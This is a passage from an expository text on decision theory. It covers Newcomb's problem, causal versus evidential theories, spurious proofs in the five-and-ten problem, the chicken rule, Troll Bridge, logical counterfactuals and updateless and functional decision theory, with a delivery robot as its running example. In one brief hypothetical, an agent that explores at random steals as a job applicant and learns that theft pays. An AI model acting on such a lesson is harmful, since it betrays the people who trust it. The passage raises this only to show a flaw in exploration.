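Brian Skyrms studied how an agent might arrive at such a mixture through deliberation. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each option, calculates which options look best, shifts its probabilities towards them and calculates again. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example with three boxes, of which the player may take one. A very accurate predictor has filled them like this:

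| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the three predictions start out equally likely, red is worth about £103 and the others £100, so the player leans towards red. Her leaning makes it more likely that the predictor foresaw red, which favours green. If her probability for each prediction follows her current inclination, she settles at two-thirds inclined towards red and one-third towards green. Both are then worth £110, so she has no reason to shift further.

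She still has to take one of the boxes, and it isn't obvious what she should do given the mixture. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce faced this question in answering an objection by Andy Egan. Egan describes an assassin who knows that pulling the trigger would be evidence that he has a brain lesion that ruins his aim. If he starts out confident in his aim, he should shoot according to simple versions of CDT, even though shooting would be evidence that he will miss. Arntzenius and Joyce both hold that he should take this evidence into account as he deliberates, and that rational deliberation may end in a probability for each option rather than a single choice. He may then regret whichever option he takes. Arntzenius thinks the regret counts against the rationality of that option, but Joyce disagrees. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should end in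 a choice.

The gritting lorry creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose the courtyard is icy on a freezing night unless the lorry has been there, the scheduler is 90% accurate, and the road is worth 5 either way. If the robot has decided on the courtyard, it should expect grit there, and the courtyard is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If it has decided on the road, it should expect ice in the courtyard, which is then worth −8. Both routes are ratifiable, so under CDT the robot can take whichever it was already inclined towards.

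Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed choosing the more ratifiable option, measured by how far it beats the alternative once the agent has decided on it. The courtyard beats the road by 8 − 5 = 3, and the road beats the courtyard by 5 − (−8) = 13. On this proposal the robot should therefore take the road, even though robots that take the courtyard average 8 and robots that take the road get 5. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent is going to take and that has better prospects than any other.

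### Why two-boxers aren't rich

The best-known argument for one-boxing rests on a similar comparison. With a 90% accurate predictor, players who take one box average $900,000 and players who take two average $101,000. One-boxers argue that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers would end up richer.

Causal theorists accept the figures but deny that they show which choice is better. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the standard reply that the predictor has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, but not because they bought business-class tickets. Most one-boxers took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while most two-boxers took $1,000 when they could otherwise have had nothing.

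A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise the player to take both boxes, whatever the opaque one contained. Causal theorists argue that since the player knows this in advance, she should take both even without such a friend. Defenders of EDT can reply that the friend has information the player lacks, and that the player has to choose using the information she has.

Defenders of the argument about riches compare groups of players whose boxes mostly had different contents, while causal theorists compare two acts by a player whose box has fixed contents. Both comparisons are accurate, so more data on what players win would not settle the disagreement about which one measures how well an agent chooses.

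It also matters when the choice takes place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can consistently advise people to cultivate a disposition to one-box before they meet the predictor, because the disposition causes the predictor to put the million in the box. They can still regard the later act of one-boxing as irrational. A designer who writes an agent's software before the predictor examines it can likewise follow CDT and still write a program that takes one box.

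### Changing what everyone follows

Disputes like this persist partly because writers claim that one theory does better than another without defining "better". Sjölander (2026) makes this complaint in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He defines the performance of a decision theory *d* as the average utility, E(*U*(*d*)), that would result if a policy-maker made everyone in a population follow *d*, perhaps through education.

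To calculate this, he models a population with structural equations. Each equation determines one variable from its causes and a random term that stands for everything else. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms, and an intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value. The variable *D* is the decision theory the agent follows, and another variable is the agent's model of the world, which may be wrong. EDT agents compare the average utility of the people in the population who perform each act, while CDT agents compare the averages that would result if everyone in the population performed it.

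Sjölander adds a third theory, personal decision theory (PDT), in which each agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility for that agent, not for the population. Suppose smoking would make 70% of people better off and 30% worse off, with a utility of 1 for the better result and 0 for the worse. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7, whereas if everyone follows PDT, only the 70% who benefit smoke and the average is 1.

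Sjölander proves that no theory outperforms PDT, and that CDT does at least as well as EDT, if agents' models are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through what they do. Assuming correct models gives PDT a large advantage, because a correct model for CDT contains population averages, whereas a correct model for PDT contains the exact outcome of each act for each agent. PDT therefore does well partly because its agents have better information. Many causal theorists already interpret CDT in terms of an individual's own probabilities, which makes it closer to PDT than Sjölander's definition suggests.

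Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect which theory the player follows. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Let *A* be 1 if the player takes both boxes and *Y* be 1 if the predictor expects this, and let both be 0 otherwise. The payoff is

$$U=xA+z(1-Y)$$

The player's age, education and other traits can affect *Y*, and so can *D*, but *A* can't. CDT and PDT agents take both boxes. EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough, and with equal accuracy for both choices the threshold is 0.5005 again. Now let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Switching everyone to CDT gains *x* and loses *z*Δ on average, so CDT performs better exactly when

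$$\Delta<\frac{x}{z}$$

With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001. Suppose the predictor looks only at age and education, which happen to correlate with people's choices. Teaching everyone CDT wouldn't change her predictions, so Δ is 0 and CDT performs better by $1,000. If she can tell from a brain scan which theory a player follows, Δ may be close to 1, and EDT performs better by almost $999,000. An EDT agent chooses based on her accuracy in the existing population, which could be the same in both cases, but whether it does well depends on Δ.

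Sjölander's answer therefore depends on a causal fact that the usual story leaves open, and on accepting the policy-maker's measure. A causal theorist could object that this measure counts the benefits of being known to follow a theory, when the question was which box to take now.

### Statistics and simulations

Neal distinguishes two ways the predictor could work. It could use statistics, which is possible now, or simulate the player's thoughts in detail, which isn't. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both cases, telling the player to take two boxes if the predictor uses statistics and one box if it runs the simulation.

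A statistical predictor sorts players into categories, such as people under 180 cm tall who have never studied philosophy, and estimates how often each category takes one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Her predictions are then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% accuracy needed for EDT to recommend taking one box.

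The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came close to running such an experiment. They told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier choices in prisoner's dilemmas and predicted what they would do next, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist and the stakes were about a dollar. But Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier choices, that would have predicted correctly about 70% of the time. As Neal notes, that figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

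Neal argues that a player should take both boxes against a statistical predictor, using an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor makes one prediction for everybody, based on what most people in the population do. Players know that 80% of the population make the same choice, but not which choice it is. A player who sees herself as typical should therefore be 80% confident that the majority will choose as she does, and under EDT she should take one box. But either everyone's box contains the million or no one's does, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population. If most people take one box, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If most take two, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000.

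An advocate of one-boxing can compare populations instead. If the two kinds of population are equally common and equally large, one-boxers average $800,000 across all of them and two-boxers average $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Neal accepts that comparisons between groups can favour cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but replies that players can't choose their group. Sjölander's policy-maker might be able to choose for them. If she taught the whole population EDT before the predictor sampled it, everyone would get $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 if she taught CDT. If she waited until the boxes were full or empty, teaching CDT would get each person $1,000 more than teaching EDT.

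Neal thinks that accuracy of around 99.99% would require a simulation of the player's thoughts, and that such a simulation would be conscious. A player then can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is simulated, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real player's box. With equal probabilities, CDT rates one box above two by

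$$\tfrac12(-1{,}000)+\tfrac12(1{,}000{,}000)=499{,}500$$

so CDT and EDT both recommend one box. The result requires the simulated player to care what happens to the real one. If she doesn't, she should choose as if she were real, and CDT again favours two boxes. With three separate simulations and a majority vote, the best strategy is to take two boxes about once in 6,000 times, which gains eight cents on average. Neal uses this to reject the idea that the player and her simulations are a single person who must always make the same choice.

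Consciousness seems to matter less to this argument than Neal suggests. He says that if the simulation weren't conscious, the player should treat it like statistical prediction and take both boxes, because she would know that she wasn't the simulation. But a program could assign some probability to being the simulated copy without being conscious. The calculation only requires that the program can't tell the two situations apart and that its goal is for the real copy to do well.

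Software is also much easier to predict than people. Neal points out that a predictor could copy an AI exactly and run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster computer. He leaves open whether an AI should choose as a human should, partly because it's unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one. Functional decision theory and its relatives don't require the agent to work out which copy it is. *Newcomb's Problem* explains that these theories treat the choice as the output of an algorithm that determines both the prediction and the act, and that they recommend taking one box.

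## What goes wrong when an agent can work out its own choice?

The campus scheduler predicts the delivery robot's route by running the robot's code. The robot has that code too, so it may be able to predict its own choice before making it. It would then have to compare the route it will take with one it knows it won't take.

Suppose the robot has worked out that it will take the road. EDT rates the courtyard by conditioning on the robot's taking it, which now has a probability of 0:

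$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{courtyard})=\frac{P(\text{safe and courtyard})}{P(\text{courtyard})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

This is undefined, so the robot has nothing to compare with the road. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard Bayesian agents can hardly avoid the problem, because the theory requires them to give every logical truth a probability of 1. The output of a known program on a known input is a logical truth, so an agent that knows its own code also knows its own action.

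CDT never divides by zero, because it doesn't condition on the act. But it needs a model in which the act is a single variable that the agent can cut off from its causes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that an accurate model of a robot would contain transistors instead of such a variable. If comparing routes can overheat the processor, a model that leaves out the transistors won't predict the overheating.

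An agent could also look for proofs of what follows from each act. This involves no division, but the agent could make a mistake that further reasoning won't correct.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all it wants is money. Demski and Garrabrant write out both the agent, *A*, and the universe, *U*, as programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
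    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    spend some time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The programs can refer to each other's code through quining, a technique that lets a program contain a description of itself. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5. One would expect it to take the $10, because each bill pays its face value and so the search should find no proof with *x* greater than *y*.

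The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of *P* would guarantee the truth of *P*, then it can prove *P*. With □*X* for "*X* is provable", this is

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

Löb's theorem shows that the system can prove □*P* → *P* only if it can also prove *P*.

Now let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

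1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. A long enough search will then find a proof of *P*. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
3. The universe will return 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent will not take the $10. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of *P* is also true.
5. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. This reasoning uses only the two programs and arithmetic, so the formal system can carry it out as well.
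6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid. The second half of *P* is false only if the agent takes the $10 and gets something other than $0. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $1 million" is true for the same reason. The fault is in the agent's design, which uses this kind of conditional to represent what would happen. The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield $0, and it can prove this because it leaves the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

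People can make equally strange predictions about acts they won't perform. Someone who knows she'll take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This is harmless because she still thinks taking the $5 would be worse. The formal agent's absurd belief is harmful because it is about the better option.

Searching for longer doesn't help. An agent with too little time finds nothing and takes the $10 by default, while extra time lets it find the spurious proof. Further reasoning can't refute *P* because *P* is true. The agent also can't learn its mistake from experience, because it never takes the $10.

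### Which proof comes first

This agent is somewhat contrived, because a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A less contrived agent would look for any proof of how much it would get by taking each bill, then take the one proved to yield more. If it looked for short proofs first, it would find that each bill yields its face value, and take the $10.

This works only while the universe is simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev imagines adding a long computation to the part of the universe's program that pays out the $10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which many of these agents are meant to model.) The genuine proof must now include the steps of that computation, but the spurious one doesn't need them and can stay about as short as before, so an agent that favours short proofs may find the spurious one first. Slepnev also describes an agent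 that acts on any valid proof that some action is best. A malicious program can give this agent a valid proof that taking the $5 is best, so checking validity doesn't protect it.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the order in which an agent checks possible payoffs can determine its choice. The agent in the paper can find out whether any given statement is provable. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If it can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove that the action leads to each possible payoff, so it records whichever one it checks first.

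Suppose the agent checks $0 first as the payoff for taking the $10 bill, and $5 first for the $5 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it would record payoffs of $0 and $5, and so it wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't, and it takes the $5. If it had checked $10 first for the $10 bill, this argument would have failed.

The problem comes from comparing actions. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent can avoid it by requiring only a proof that its chosen action is good enough. If the agent needs at least $7, it can take the $5 only after proving the false statement that it gets at least $7. But someone has to choose the threshold, and an agent that needs only $3 might take either bill. An agent that switches from a default action only when it can prove that another pays more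 is still comparing actions, so it remains vulnerable.

### Uncertainty about the hardware

Real machines break down, so no agent can be completely sure what it will do. This uncertainty gives every action a positive probability and prevents the division by zero, but it may not prevent spurious proofs. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

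A defined answer may still not be sensible. In one example, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would therefore be a sign that the agent was insane and that many other bad consequences would follow.

The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it enters the courtyard only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, and a damaged robot falls 90% of the time. Given that it enters, its expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so it takes the road, which is worth 5. This calculation keeps even an undamaged robot on the road, though it would average 6 in the courtyard. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the conditional probabilities include correlations with whatever might actually cause the act, which are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose it.

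### Forced exploration

An agent could find out what its neglected options are like by sometimes acting at random. Without such experiments, even an agent that learns from experience can get stuck, as Scott Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. His agent takes its beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that sets probabilities for mathematical statements the way a betting market sets prices. One rich trader in this market bets that the $10 would pay badly if the agent took it. The agent therefore takes the $5, which cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

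The usual fix is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε. The trader's bets then sometimes count, and the agent learns to take the $10 except when it explores. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

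Random actions can be disastrous if an option is irreversible. An agent that explores at random can also learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who won't steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's code. The interviewer may not predict a theft that comes from random exploration, or the theft may go unpunished because it was a one-off, so the agent may learn that stealing is worthwhile. If it stole as a policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

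In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent keeps whichever bill it takes, and also gets $100 if a predictor expected it to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent, so neither can foresee when the agent will explore. When it does, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, so taking the $10 always earns $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent gets about $10 a round when it could have had about $105. The agent follows EDT, which is supposed to take such predictions into account, but exploration has kept it from learning how its choice is connected to the prediction. A causal theorist may still approve of the choice, as in Newcomb's problem.

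### Taking any action the agent can prove it won't take

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes a repair that Vladimir Nesov proposed for agents that use proofs. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it can, it takes that option immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, and others call it the chicken rule.

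Suppose the agent could prove that taking the $10 bill would pay $0. It can also prove from the universe's code that taking the bill would pay $10. Both can be true only if it doesn't take the bill, so it could prove that it doesn't. The chicken rule would then make it take the bill, and the formal system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, so the agent finds the real payoffs and takes the $10. A similar argument shows that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs its code.

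Slepnev and Benson-Tilsen give their agents a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. Within this model, Benson-Tilsen proves that the chicken rule is essentially the only way to guarantee the best result. An agent that knows only the possible actions and payoffs must check the highest possible payoff first for every action. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some action, that action would then look at least as good as any other, which has much the same effect as the rule.

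Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. He also doubts whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule, and notes that the rule is hard to extend to probabilities.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, mostly worked out by Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule itself leads the agent astray. The agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. In the simplest version, the payoffs are:

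| | Peano arithmetic is consistent | Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 10 | −10 |
| Wade through the stream | 0 | 0 |

Mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge should be safe. The agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove for each action and crosses only if it can prove that crossing has a higher payoff than wading.

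Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields a utility of −10. If it crosses, it must also have proved that crossing yields a higher utility, and the two results together prove that it doesn't cross. But a proof in arithmetic can also trace the agent's code and show that it does cross, so arithmetic is inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and it wades through the stream.

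This agent has an understandable reason to stay off the bridge. It acts only on proofs, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, which is odd because it treats crossing as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to take a small risk. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, the expected utility of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. Demski gives such an agent a chicken rule, under which it crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and has the troll blow up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of this rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing has a utility of −10. It assigns probability 1 to anything it has proved, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and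 the bridge would explode. The argument then continues as before. The agent wouldn't cross even if an explosion had a utility of only −0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but a probabilistic agent still has the problem because it accepts whatever it can prove. Exploration doesn't help either if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski describes a learning agent that may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. A reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe.

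One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. On this view, the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent could do. Demski compares this to rejecting a chess move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would bungle the moves that followed. But a player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding that it is bad. The comparison is most convincing for the agent that uses probabilities, whose only reason to be certain of an explosion is the circular argument.

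*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the two problems as a dilemma. Spurious proofs can mislead an agent that accepts proofs about what it will do, but an agent willing to defy such proofs is vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Spurious proofs are the more common danger, so Demski doesn't recommend simply dropping the chicken rule.

### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

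The chicken rule keeps an agent from knowing its choice in advance. Levi, who rejected the probabilities that Jeffrey's agents give to their own acts, would similarly bar people from assigning probabilities to the options they are deliberating about. His slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Wolfgang Spohn agrees with him, while Joyce and Alan Hájek think someone can treat an action as a live option and still assign it a probability.

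*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, by Wlodek Rabinowicz, examines an argument about bets. If a probability is a betting rate, the bets an agent accepts should reveal it. Suppose the robot values the courtyard at 6 and the road at 5, and is offered a bet that costs 100 and pays 102 if it takes the road. It should accept, take the road and end up with 7. It should refuse a bet that costs 1 and pays 1.5, because the road would then be worth only 5.5. If the bets were on an ordinary event, accepting the first would indicate a probability of at least 0.98, and refusing the second would indicate one below 0.67. The robot's bets depend on how much it would gain by changing its route, so they don't measure any probability it had beforehand. Spohn and Levi add that such probabilities would not help the agent choose.

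Hájek replies to this and several other arguments in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), and suggests many uses for such probabilities. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) objects that he overlooks the most plausible version of the view he rejects. Levi defends his position against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. The betting argument is strong if probabilities are defined by betting rates, but an agent's program can store a probability that it never bets on.

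If Spohn and Levi are right, a rational agent shouldn't give its own act a probability of 0 while deliberating, so EDT's division by zero shouldn't arise. But a machine with access to its own code and enough time could still derive what it will do, so its designers would need something like the chicken rule to prevent that. The agent in the five-and-ten problem also assigns no probabilities to its acts, but it still goes wrong because of a proof about what would follow from them. If Joyce and Hájek are right, the agent may predict itself, but it still needs a way to evaluate an act it has ruled out, and neither side's view provides one.

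### What a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to do

Since the agent is a fixed program that returns 5, supposing that it returns 10 means supposing something logically impossible. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow from such a supposition. Soares and Fallenstein note in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that some of these claims seem sensible. For example, it seems true that internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. P = NP is widely believed to be false, but the claim about cryptography would still seem true after someone proved that P ≠ NP. In ordinary logic, however, everything follows from a falsehood, so logic alone can't distinguish this claim from a silly one.

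A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to make that distinction. It should imply that the agent would get $10 if it took the $10, even when the agent can prove that it won't take it. It should also specify what else would change if the agent chose differently. If the delivery robot's program returned "courtyard" instead of "road", the scheduler's copy of the program should return "courtyard" too, while arithmetic and the weather should stay the same. Functional decision theory needs such a theory because it rates each option by supposing that a fixed function returned that option.

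Soares and Fallenstein first try adding algorithms to Pearl's causal graphs. Changing an algorithm's output would then change everything that depends on it, including copies elsewhere. But somebody has to find those copies, which may be disguised or written in another programming language. An opponent may also copy the agent only 80% of the time, or rely on a rough model of it, and nobody has a general rule for how much a change in the agent's output should change such an opponent's choice.

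Their second attempt uses proofs instead of searching for copies. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. This works when the procedure is choosing for itself, for the same reason the chicken rule works, but it can fail when the procedure evaluates another program. Suppose a program always returns Low, in a world where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't return Medium, so it can also prove that if the program returns Medium, the outcome is worth 3. If it checks Medium before High, it reports Medium as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a program has options at all, or is more like a rock with "Low" written on it.

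Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. Under this conjecture, Y is what would happen if X were true whenever "if X then Y" has a much shorter proof than "if X then not Y". Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 1 if it finds a proof that action 1 yields a utility of 10, and otherwise takes action 2, which yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. When the length of the agent's search is limited, there is a short proof that action 1 yields 0, but any proof that it yields 10 must be long. The conjecture therefore implies that arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

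Eisenstat traces the error to a step in the short proof that reasons from the action back to its cause. In that step, the agent taking action 1 implies that its search succeeded. The inference is valid, but in causal reasoning an intervention cuts the links between an act and its causes, and logic has no accepted equivalent. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* offers a revised conjecture, but another of Eisenstat's counterexamples refutes it. *Counterfactual Induction* uses proof length to give well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but those answers may not be the right ones for making a choice.

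Other researchers change the agent's beliefs or its logic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) fills in the conditional probabilities that would otherwise be 0/0 by letting the agent infer that it is in a different universe from the actual one. These probabilities depend on which other universes the agent considers. If the agent has broken down in most of them, the cosmic-ray problem returns. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of belief in which Löb's theorem no longer causes inconsistency. Such a logic might block the spurious proofs, but the agent would still need a way to work out what would happen if it chose differently.

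In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests looking for rules of consistency, like those probability theory sets for beliefs, rather than uniquely correct answers. An agent could hold almost any expectations about its options, as long as its expectations for the action it took could be tested against what happened. In Troll Bridge, the agent could then expect crossing to go well even when supposing it had proved otherwise. It would therefore cross under that supposition, and the argument that crossing leads to an explosion would fail.

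But Demski also argues that this gives the agent too much freedom. If its expectations about an action differ from its conditional expectations, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. He therefore wants the two to agree in situations that actually arise, but to be able to differ in hypothetical ones, such as the supposition in Troll Bridge. An agent could achieve this by learning both kinds of expectation from experience but computing them separately. When he published the proposal in 2021, he had not yet constructed a decision theory that worked this way.

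## Should an agent choose an act, an algorithm's output or a whole policy?

CDT and EDT both evaluate the acts available to an agent when it chooses. If the campus scheduler runs the delivery robot's code to predict its route, the robot could instead evaluate what that code should output, both on the scheduler's computer and on its own. It could also evaluate which policy would have been best before the day began. Evaluating outputs and evaluating policies are separate changes to decision theory, but writers often merge them because functional decision theory (FDT) makes both.

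### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's first proposal was timeless decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation. The agent rates each option by supposing that the computation returns that option wherever someone runs or predicts that computation. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it still updates its beliefs on what it sees before choosing.

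Yudkowsky published a full account in 2010. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had by then proposed a theory without the updating. His agent is a program *S* that receives an input *X*, containing its memories and sensor data, and must return an output *Y*. It has a list of programs that might be the world, some of which run *S* as a subroutine. For each possible output, a "mathematical intuition" module estimates how those programs would run if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*. The agent then returns

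$$Y^*=\arg\max_Y\sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

where *E* contains one complete history for each program on the list, and *P*<sub>Y</sub>(*E*) is the probability of those histories if the output is *Y*.

The agent never discards the worlds that its input rules out. Most of them don't affect which output is best, because they don't depend on how *S* responds to *X*. But a world in which somebody only predicts the response to *X* does depend on it, so it can still affect the choice. This approach became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

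Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, which can leave copies of an agent unable to coordinate. Suppose two delivery robots run the same program with different serial numbers, and each route has room for one robot. Neither robot can choose well without knowing what the program returns for the other number. Dai's later version chooses a whole mapping *f* from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its value as

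$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. The program finds the best mapping before it considers its input, then looks up the output. Both robots arrive at the same mapping, provided they break ties in the same way, and it might send robot 1 through the courtyard and robot 2 by the road.

Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in 2017 as a successor to these ideas. Philosophers had made related proposals. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argued that leading to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves in advance can count against a decision rule. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal, notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that the theory closely resembles earlier work by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.

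### Two calculators

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory by changing one part of the formula for CDT:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline P,\underline G,\underline x)=a)\big)$$

*P* contains the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, *x* is what the agent has observed, and *V* is utility. CDT applies the *do* operator to a variable for the agent's physical act. FDT applies it to a variable for the output of the agent's decision function, and the underlined letters identify the inputs to that function. So under FDT, the agent's model includes a variable for the result of the calculation the agent is doing. This isn't circular, because a model can contain a variable whose value the agent doesn't yet know.

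The graph must show what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, even if neither affects the other. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6,288 and 1,048, both show 7,336, so someone who sees one display can infer the other. The calculators' colours have no such dependence, even if both happen to be pink, because repainting one wouldn't change the other.

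A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the other calculator. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected value under FDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The smoking lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so the probability of cancer stays the same when FDT supposes a different output, and FDT recommends smoking.

FDT and EDT also disagree about a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor knows whether this is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house has termites or she will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying would mean there are no termites, and refusing would mean there are. EDT therefore recommends paying, even if she knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly,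 so the tickle defence doesn't help.

But paying doesn't protect the house. If the probability of termites is 2%, a homeowner who would refuse loses $20,000 on average to termites, and one who would pay loses another $980 to the predictor. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use a version of the Damascus story in which Death's predictions are perfect and survival is worth $1,000,000. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin that gives him an even chance of escape. Under FDT, going straight to either city is worth nothing, so he should buy the coin. Under CDT, once the man has assigned probabilities to where Death will be, at least one city seems to give him an even chance or better, so the coin isn't worth the dollar. Schwarz denies that CDT goes wrong in cases of this kind.

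### Before and after the observation

In the frost light example, the delivery robot made the same choices whether it rated policies in advance or acts afterwards. The two methods can disagree when somebody predicts how an agent will respond to an observation.

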